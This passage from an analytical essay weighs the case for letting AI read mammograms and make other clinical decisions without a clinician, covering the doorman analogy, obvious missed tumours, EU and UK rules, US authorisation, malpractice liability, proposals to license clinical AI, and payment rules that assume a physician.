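Wachter also warns that people may not notice everything physicians do until they are gone. He compares physicians to hotel doormen. A hotel that thinks its doorman only opens the door will replace him with an automatic door, and may then discover that he also called taxis, recognised guests and watched who came in. Wachter agrees with Emanuel and his co-authors that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy case into an accurate summary, but he thinks they neglect the many other things physicians bring to a consultation, and the likelihood that patients will continue to value them. The AMA's framework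 for physicians' role, which Owens describes, similarly lists human connection and clinical judgement among physicians' lasting responsibilities.

Comparing the accuracy of AI and clinicians can miss some of what clinicians contribute, even when the task is only to read an image. Clinicians can notice that an image is blurred, for example, and in the MASAI trial they recalled women because of symptoms the women had reported.

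In a reply that Wachter published in September 2026, Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the analogy wonderful but inapplicable, because keeping doormen "doesn’t cause deaths". They write that physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs considered inappropriate for their age. They compare keeping a physician in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

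The reply is right that a clinician's hidden contributions have to be weighed against the harm of any mistakes the clinician adds. But the figures for diagnosis and prescribing cover physicians' mistakes in general, so they show how much medicine needs to improve, not how many patients would be harmed by keeping a physician who works with an accurate AI. That number depends on premise 2, which holds for some tasks and not for others. Also, a doctor who has just examined the patient often knows something important that the AI cannot detect, while a driver seldom knows anything important that the car's sensors cannot detect.

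A better reply is that the person who reads the scan does not also have to comfort the patient or ask about a new lump. The oncologist Vinay Prasad makes this argument about comforting patients. Oncologists may spend only about 5% of their week on long conversations about the end of life, and a nurse with an excellent bedside manner could have some of those conversations instead. In screening, the staff who take the mammogram could ask about symptoms and check whether the image is sharp.

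That works for contributions the hospital knows about. For contributions it doesn't know about, the sensible precaution is to remove clinicians from one task at a time, keep them at some sites for comparison and make sure they can return. The doorman example is a good argument against removing clinicians suddenly and completely. It is a weaker argument against partial automation, because radiologists would still read the suspicious mammograms and might notice what has gone wrong.

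### A cancer that any radiologist would have seen

The hardest case for AI alone is when it misses fewer cancers overall but misses some that are obvious to people. Suppose a programme screens 125,000 women, 1,000 of whom have cancer. Radiologists would miss 200 of the cancers, and the AI would miss 150.

| | Radiologists find it | Radiologists miss it |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds it | 750 | 100 |
| AI misses it | 50 | 100 |

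Suppose that switching to the AI helps 100 women and harms 50, and that 20 of those 50 had large tumours that any radiologist would have spotted. One of the 20 learns this about her own tumour when another hospital reviews her old mammogram. Does she have a complaint that the other women with missed cancers don't have?

She might say that the programme failed at something easy. If a radiologist had missed such an obvious tumour, people would suspect carelessness. Software that misses it has not been careless, because some images that are easy for people are hard for AI, and vice versa. If the programme had kept its radiologists, each of the 100 women whom the AI helps could have complained that software would have found her cancer.

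The switch does not treat her unfairly in advance either. Before the screening, no woman knows which cell of the table she will be in. If she has cancer, the AI lowers the chance of missing it from 20% to 15%, so every woman has a reason to prefer it, including those whose cancer it later misses. This argument fails if some women could have known beforehand that the AI was likely to miss their cancer. A woman with breast implants, for example, could fairly object to software that nobody had validated for women like her.

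So she does not have a special complaint merely because a radiologist would have seen her tumour. Her complaint is much stronger if the programme could have caught it with little extra work and few extra false alarms, without losing the AI's other detections. Suppose a radiologist spent 15 seconds on each of the roughly 117,000 mammograms that the AI cleared, and could recall more women but not overrule the AI's own recalls. This would take about 490 hours. If it found all 20 plain tumours and also recalled one healthy woman in 400, it would add about 290 false alarms, or 15 for each cancer found. Many people would think that worthwhile. If the programme knew about the pattern and refused to add this check, it would owe her a better justification than an improved average.

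The check might not work well. Radiologists who expect the AI to be right may not look carefully, as may have happened with some in PRAIM, and the programme would then pay for a safeguard that did not work. A second AI trained to recognise obvious tumours might do better. Either way, the objection is that the programme failed to take a reasonable precaution. It applies as much to partial automation as to AI alone, because in both cases only the software reads the mammograms it clears.

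Obvious mistakes could also harm other women by putting them off screening. A newspaper photograph of a large tumour that software classified as normal would probably frighten people more than statistics about 100 earlier diagnoses would reassure them. In this example, the AI finds 850 cancers and the radiologists would find 800. If fear kept just over 6% of women with cancer away from screening, the programme would find fewer cancers than before the switch.

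## What the law requires and who is liable

A hospital that wants an AI to decide alone faces two kinds of legal obstacle. Some laws require a person to take part. Others allow the hospital to remove the clinician but make doing so expensive, for example because insurers pay only for readings by a physician. Neither is evidence that patients do better with a clinician. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* points out that traditional healthcare law assumes professionals and institutions make the decisions. Lawmakers can revise rules written before software could read a scan.

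### Does the EU's AI Act require a person on every case?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that an outside body has to assess before sale, such as Vara's mammography software. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Under the text amended in July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

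- understand the system's limits and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation"
- stop the system.

The wording of Article 14 suggests that nobody has to check each case. People need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification alone, the article normally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Legislators would hardly have needed to add that rule if the article already required someone to check every output.

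Vara interprets the act as requiring a human "on the loop" and presents its monitoring system as meeting that requirement. The argument is strong as it applies to spotting faults and stopping the software. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces a passage from the act's preamble under which systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they cannot override. An automatic return to full reading by radiologists fits that description well.

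The argument is weaker on overriding individual results. Radiologists can't reverse a normal result that none of them has seen, and by the time the monitoring raises an alarm, some women will already have had their letters. But the programme probably satisfies Article 14 if staff can send any mammogram to a radiologist before the result goes out, for instance because a woman has mentioned a lump, even if radiologists don't have to look at every one. If nobody could intercept the software's results before they went out, Vara's position would be hard to defend. Somebody also has to receive the alarms and have the authority to act on them, because the act requires oversight by people and the monitoring system is itself software.

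No regulator has had to settle this, because Article 14 does not yet bind medical devices. It was due to apply to them in August 2027, but an amending law postponed the date. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives the law's publication date as 24 July 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) now gives the new deadline as 2 August 2028. Vara received its certificate under the separate rules for medical devices, so the certificate does not officially confirm that the software complies with Article 14. Companies that follow official European standards will be presumed to comply with the act, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

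Article 14 may not apply to medical devices. The European Commission has proposed exempting them from the high-risk requirements unless it later reimposes particular ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the wider reform of the device rules on 3 December 2026. That day the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent testing, but the warning is fair. Without Article 14, the duty to keep someone watching an autonomous system would depend on the device rules, which regulators wrote without such systems in mind.

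### Device classes and automated decisions

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could do.

| Possible result of a wrong decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less serious | IIa |

A higher class brings closer scrutiny before sale. The rule does not depend on whether a clinician reviews the output, so an assistive product and an autonomous one can fall into the same class, although the maker of the autonomous product needs evidence for that use. The boundaries between classes are debatable, because a missed breast cancer can be as deadly as a missed melanoma. Vara's breast cancer software is in Class IIb, while DERM, which can discharge patients with harmless skin lesions, received a Class III certificate in 2025.

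The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, comes closer to a ban. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Such decisions can be based on health data only if the person explicitly consents or a law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

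A woman who receives a normal result goes without further tests because of it, which matters a great deal if she has cancer. A screening programme would therefore be unwise to argue that a normal result changes nothing for her, and would do better to obtain explicit consent or ask for a national law. If the software reads her mammogram on the basis of her consent, she must also be able to have a person review the result. Article 22 therefore gives legal force to something like the right to refuse that some ethicists defend. Providing this review is manageable under partial automation, where the programme still employs radiologists, but harder for a programme that has let them all go.

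A hospital cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having a clinician approve every AI result. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement has to be meaningful, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders relied heavily on it. Having a radiologist spend a few seconds confirming each AI result might not be enough.

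### X-rays and British rules

X-rays, including mammograms, come under another set of rules because radiation can cause cancer. A 2013 EU directive requires every medical exposure to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, meaning a doctor or another health professional entitled to take that role. This responsibility includes evaluating the outcome. A practitioner can be responsible for a result without reading the image, so the directive may allow software to read it instead. But a practitioner would still have to accept responsibility for mammograms that no person reads, and this could be a greater obstacle for Vara than Article 14.

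The UK's equivalent is the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017. They require the employer to ensure that a clinical evaluation of each patient's exposure is recorded. The evaluator need not be a doctor, and trained radiographers report many X-rays in the NHS. But the regulations are usually read as reserving the task for trained people whom the employer has entitled to do it, which rules out software acting alone. They don't cover photographs of skin, which helps explain why an AI can discharge NHS patients with harmless moles while a person still reports chest X-rays.

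The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, does not require a clinician to review every output, and Great Britain still accepts devices with European certificates. So the MHRA may allow a product to work alone while the radiation rules prevent a hospital from using it that way. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The UK has loosened its version of Article 22 but kept strict limits on significant automated decisions that rely on health data.

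### Authorisation in the United States

The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, which can be making a diagnostic decision without a clinician. Developers of assistive software commonly show that clinicians detect more disease with it than without it, while developers of autonomous software have to show that it is accurate enough by itself. Before the trial of IDx-DR, its developers agreed with the FDA that its sensitivity had to exceed 85% and its specificity 82.5%. They did not have to show that it outperformed eye doctors. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also created a device category for such software, which gave later eye-screening systems an easier route to market.

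Some assistive software needs no FDA authorisation. Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The developer of a language model that reads patients' notes may be able to avoid FDA review by keeping a doctor in the decision, which is a strong commercial reason to do so whether or not it improves accuracy.

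Mammograms are a special case because federal regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 require a qualified physician to interpret them and to be identified in the report. In Europe, Vara's certificate permits its software to close mammograms without a physician reading them. Lawmakers or regulators would have to change the rules before software could do this in the United States, even if a trial proved that women did better.

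States regulate the practice of medicine, so FDA authorisation doesn't settle whether an AI may replace a doctor. Texas lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis but requires them to review the records it creates. Illinois prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. California bars insurers from using AI to deny coverage, but that doesn't govern who may read a scan. By May 2026, at least 47 states were considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI, according to Penn LDI (2026), a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

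Utah has gone furthest in the other direction. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax some state rules for a company for a limited time, and the two prescribing pilots rely on such agreements. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the first pilot, run by the company Doctronic. The board said it had learned of the pilot only after the launch, and that going ahead without proper clinical oversight "potentially places Utah citizens at risk". Utah still began its second pilot in October. A waiver is a sensible way to collect evidence that nobody could legally collect otherwise, but the state should tell the board, which disciplines doctors, before a pilot reaches patients. Utah cannot waive federal rules, so it could not allow software to read mammograms alone.

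*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) describes the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a federal bill that would allow AI to prescribe drugs without a person signing off. The AI would need both FDA authorisation and permission from the state. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if it passed, it would not change who may read a scan.

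### Following or rejecting the AI

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused harm. A wrong diagnosis is not negligent in itself. In England, a doctor is usually safe if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did and that opinion stands up to logic. American courts rely heavily on what doctors customarily do. For a clinician using an AI, the risk of losing a case after a patient comes to harm looks roughly like this:

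| | AI's advice matches usual practice | AI's advice departs from usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows it | Low | High |
| Clinician rejects it | High | Low |

The table does not include the AI's accuracy. A clinician who follows unusual advice from a very accurate AI can still be held liable the one time it is wrong, and gets no legal credit for the times it was right. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* cites a legal analysis that supports this, finding that courts still hold individual clinicians to the existing standard of care and that relying on an AI gives them only limited protection. Clinicians are legally safest when they use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes most of the benefit of an AI that is better than they are.

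In lawsuits over image reading, the question is usually whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. If an AI marked it and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the patient's lawyer has a record of that. Patients rarely sue over an unnecessary recall, so a cautious radiologist has a reason to recall everyone the AI flags. If the radiologists in the MASAI trial had recalled every woman to whom the software gave its highest score, the recall rate would have been at least 7.2% instead of 2.1%.

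Developers of assistive software have better protection in the United States. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor about a product's risks has generally met its duty to the patient as well. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that the doctrine concentrates liability on clinicians and shields developers, even for failures that clinicians have little chance of detecting. This is a legal form of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

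### When no clinician is involved

If an AI decides alone, a developer should find the learned intermediary defence much harder to use, because no doctor stands between the developer and the patient. The patient also has no clinician to sue for the reading. Hospitals are normally liable for their employees' negligence, but no employee read the scan. The patient would have to show the hospital was negligent in some other way, for example by ignoring signs that the software had become less accurate after a change of scanner.

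Suing the developer is becoming easier in the EU. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, and a revised Product Liability Directive now covers much of the same subject matter. The revised directive treats software as a product and imposes strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. British product liability law dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software sold on its own.

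Strict liability still requires a defect. If a developer states that its software misses 9% of cancers and it does, a missed cancer does not prove that the software is defective. A patient might have to show that the software performed worse than promised at the patient's hospital, or that it missed a tumour so obvious that people are entitled to expect the software to find it. The directive lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is plausible, but nobody knows yet how courts will apply this to a missed tumour.

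These rules can reward hospitals for choosing the arrangement that misses more cancers. Suppose clinicians assisted by an AI miss 60 cancers a year at a hospital, and the AI alone would miss 50. Only six of the 60 patients win damages, because most of the clinicians' misses are not negligent. If the law compensated everyone whose cancer the software missed, removing the clinicians would prevent 10 missed cancers but raise the number of payouts from six to 50. If nobody could prove a defect in the software, there would be no payouts, and the hospital would save money by removing its clinicians even if the AI missed 100 cancers. A fairer rule would judge software as courts judge radiologists, by whether a competent reader would have missed the same thing, or would compensate patients for missed disease whether a clinician or software missed it.

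Some developers have accepted liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, which sells the eye-screening system LumineticsCore, takes responsibility for the system's results and carries medical malpractice insurance. Doctronic also has malpractice cover for its AI. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance. Penultimate's *Who is responsible when the software acts*, an investor's newsletter, takes insurers' interest as a sign that they can estimate the risk. An insurer can estimate it more easily for a system that makes one kind of decision thousands of times than for a chatbot that answers any question. Insurance also gives developers a reason to keep measuring their systems' mistakes, if premiums rise with those mistakes.

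Accepting liability also makes commercial sense for these companies. Few primary care doctors would buy a system that diagnoses eye disease if they were liable for results they are not trained to check.

### Could malpractice law push doctors out?

So far, liability has mostly been a reason to keep a clinician. The lawyers Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that it could eventually become a reason to remove one. Once an AI is demonstrably better at diagnosis, they reasoned, a doctor who doesn't use it would fall below the standard of care. At first the doctor and the AI may do best together because they make different mistakes. But as the AI improves, a doctor who overrules it would more often be wrong and would find it harder to justify doing so in court. Hospitals and insurers would then push to leave the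 diagnosis to the AI.

Froomkin and his co-authors thought this could harm patients. With few doctors still practising diagnosis, hardly anyone would be able to catch the AI's mistakes. New systems would increasingly learn from diagnoses made by earlier systems instead of from independent human judgements. Malpractice law would then have helped to lower the quality of care it is supposed to raise. They proposed changing the standard of care so that physicians keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

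The first step of the argument is plausible, because courts have occasionally required more of clinicians than their profession's custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although their colleagues did not routinely test patients under 40. Few courts followed that decision, but failing to use a cheap AI that reliably found a blinding disease would be a similar case.

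The later steps of the argument are less certain. A duty to use an AI does not allow a hospital to work without a doctor, and where the law reserves a task for people, malpractice claims cannot remove them from it. The AI's superiority also has to be demonstrable at the hospital in question, and so far it rarely is for image reading.

If the AI does become clearly better, the remedy has a drawback that Froomkin and his co-authors could not have measured in 2019. The meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that when the AI was better than people, adding them usually made it less accurate. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a law that put the clinician from the earlier numerical example in every decision would cause about 46 extra mistakes per 1,000 patients now to prevent a possible decline later. Today's patients would bear these mistakes, without being asked, for the benefit of future patients.

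Their concern about lost skills is still a good one, though the evidence of deskilling is unsettled. But clinicians can stay in practice without a veto over every result. The NHS expects each person who reads screening mammograms to read at least 5,000 a year. If software decided every result for 100,000 women and people independently read a random 5%, there would be enough work for only one reader. If software decided only the low-scoring mammograms, as in the Córdoba trial, there would be enough for 14 readers, compared with 40 under double reading. Partial automation would therefore preserve much of the skill that the remedy is meant to protect, through work that patients need.

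A better legal duty would fall on the health system, which could be required to keep enough skilled readers, collect diagnoses made independently of the AI, and investigate missed disease. Regulators would probably have to create this duty, because courts deciding one patient's claim are badly placed to do so.

### Licensing an AI like a doctor

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed licensing AI instead in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in JAMA on 29 April 2026. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will become the best care, which makes their agreement on how to regulate it somewhat more credible. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of an AI providing primary care at a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors.

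The AI would first sit all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialty exams, and would have to match or beat the median recent human candidate. Clinicians would then supervise it and review its cases, much as they do for junior doctors. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting. For example, it could question patients and suggest what to do next, but a clinician would still have to approve prescriptions. The licence would need renewal every year or two. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would run the system. Its certification would bind the states, though they would still decide matters such as supervision and which tasks an AI may perform.

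The exams are the weakest part of licensing AI. Language models do very well on written questions, but a high score is little evidence of how they handle a patient who leaves out an important symptom. For software that reads only mammograms, a general medical exam is irrelevant. The supervised period is a much better test, but it has to be long. Even 3,000 cases without a serious mistake would only show, by the rule of thumb for audits, that such mistakes probably occur in fewer than one case in 1,000. New doctors don't have to prove even that much, but a doctor with a dangerous blind spot harms the patients of only one practice. The same fault in a licensed AI could harm patients at thousands of clinics before anyone noticed.

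Tying the licence to a setting is better than authorising a product once for the whole country. Bergman cites the Epic sepsis model as a reason for hospitals to test any system on their own patients. He also argues that government review of AI models before release, such as the one set out in a 2026 executive order, is at the wrong level, because the risk to patients arises where a clinic uses the model.

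An earlier version of the idea by Bressman and colleagues, described by Penn LDI, would give existing bodies more of the work. The FDA would keep its role before a product's release, selected health systems would supervise the trial period, and state medical boards could handle discipline. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk tasks or an AI with a restricted licence, and developers would become liable as the AI gained autonomy. That seems right in principle, since whoever controls a decision should be liable for mistakes in it.

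Other groups want the states to issue the licences. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model law from ALEC, an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators, would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider, with its own advisory board and state-funded payment. The Cicero Institute's closely related *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would also declare that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. A licensing board needs protection both from doctors, who have a financial interest in keeping AI out, and from developers, who have one in bringing it in.

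### Payment rules that assume a clinician

Emanuel told Southwick that regulation, liability and payment must all be resolved before autonomous AI can spread, and that "none of them are set up". Diabetic eye screening is a partial exception on all three. The FDA has authorised autonomous AI for this use, a developer accepts liability for it, and since 2021 American doctors have had a billing code for eye examinations that software interprets by itself. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays for these examinations.

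Most other readings have no such code. Medicare commonly splits the payment for a scan into a technical part, for the equipment and staff, and a professional part, for the physician's interpretation. If only software interprets the scan, no physician has earned the professional part. New codes for AI don't solve this quickly. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* gives the example of a code introduced in January 2025 for software that detects heart failure on ultrasound videos of the heart. The code is temporary and doesn't guarantee payment, and converting such codes to permanent ones is slow.

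Suppose an insurer pays $100 for taking a scan and $40 for a physician's reading. A hospital that lets the AI decide alone receives $100, while one whose radiologist glances at the AI's result for 10 seconds and signs it receives $140. Even if no law forbids the first arrangement, the second is far more profitable, and it may give patients little or no extra protection.

The incentive is reversed in health systems that pay radiologists a salary, such as the NHS. Every reading the software takes over frees time the hospital has already paid for, so the hospital gains from removing the radiologist even when the AI is slightly worse. An insurer could avoid both problems by paying the same amount for an accurate result however the hospital produces it. But the insurer would have to check accuracy, which insurers do not routinely do for human readers.
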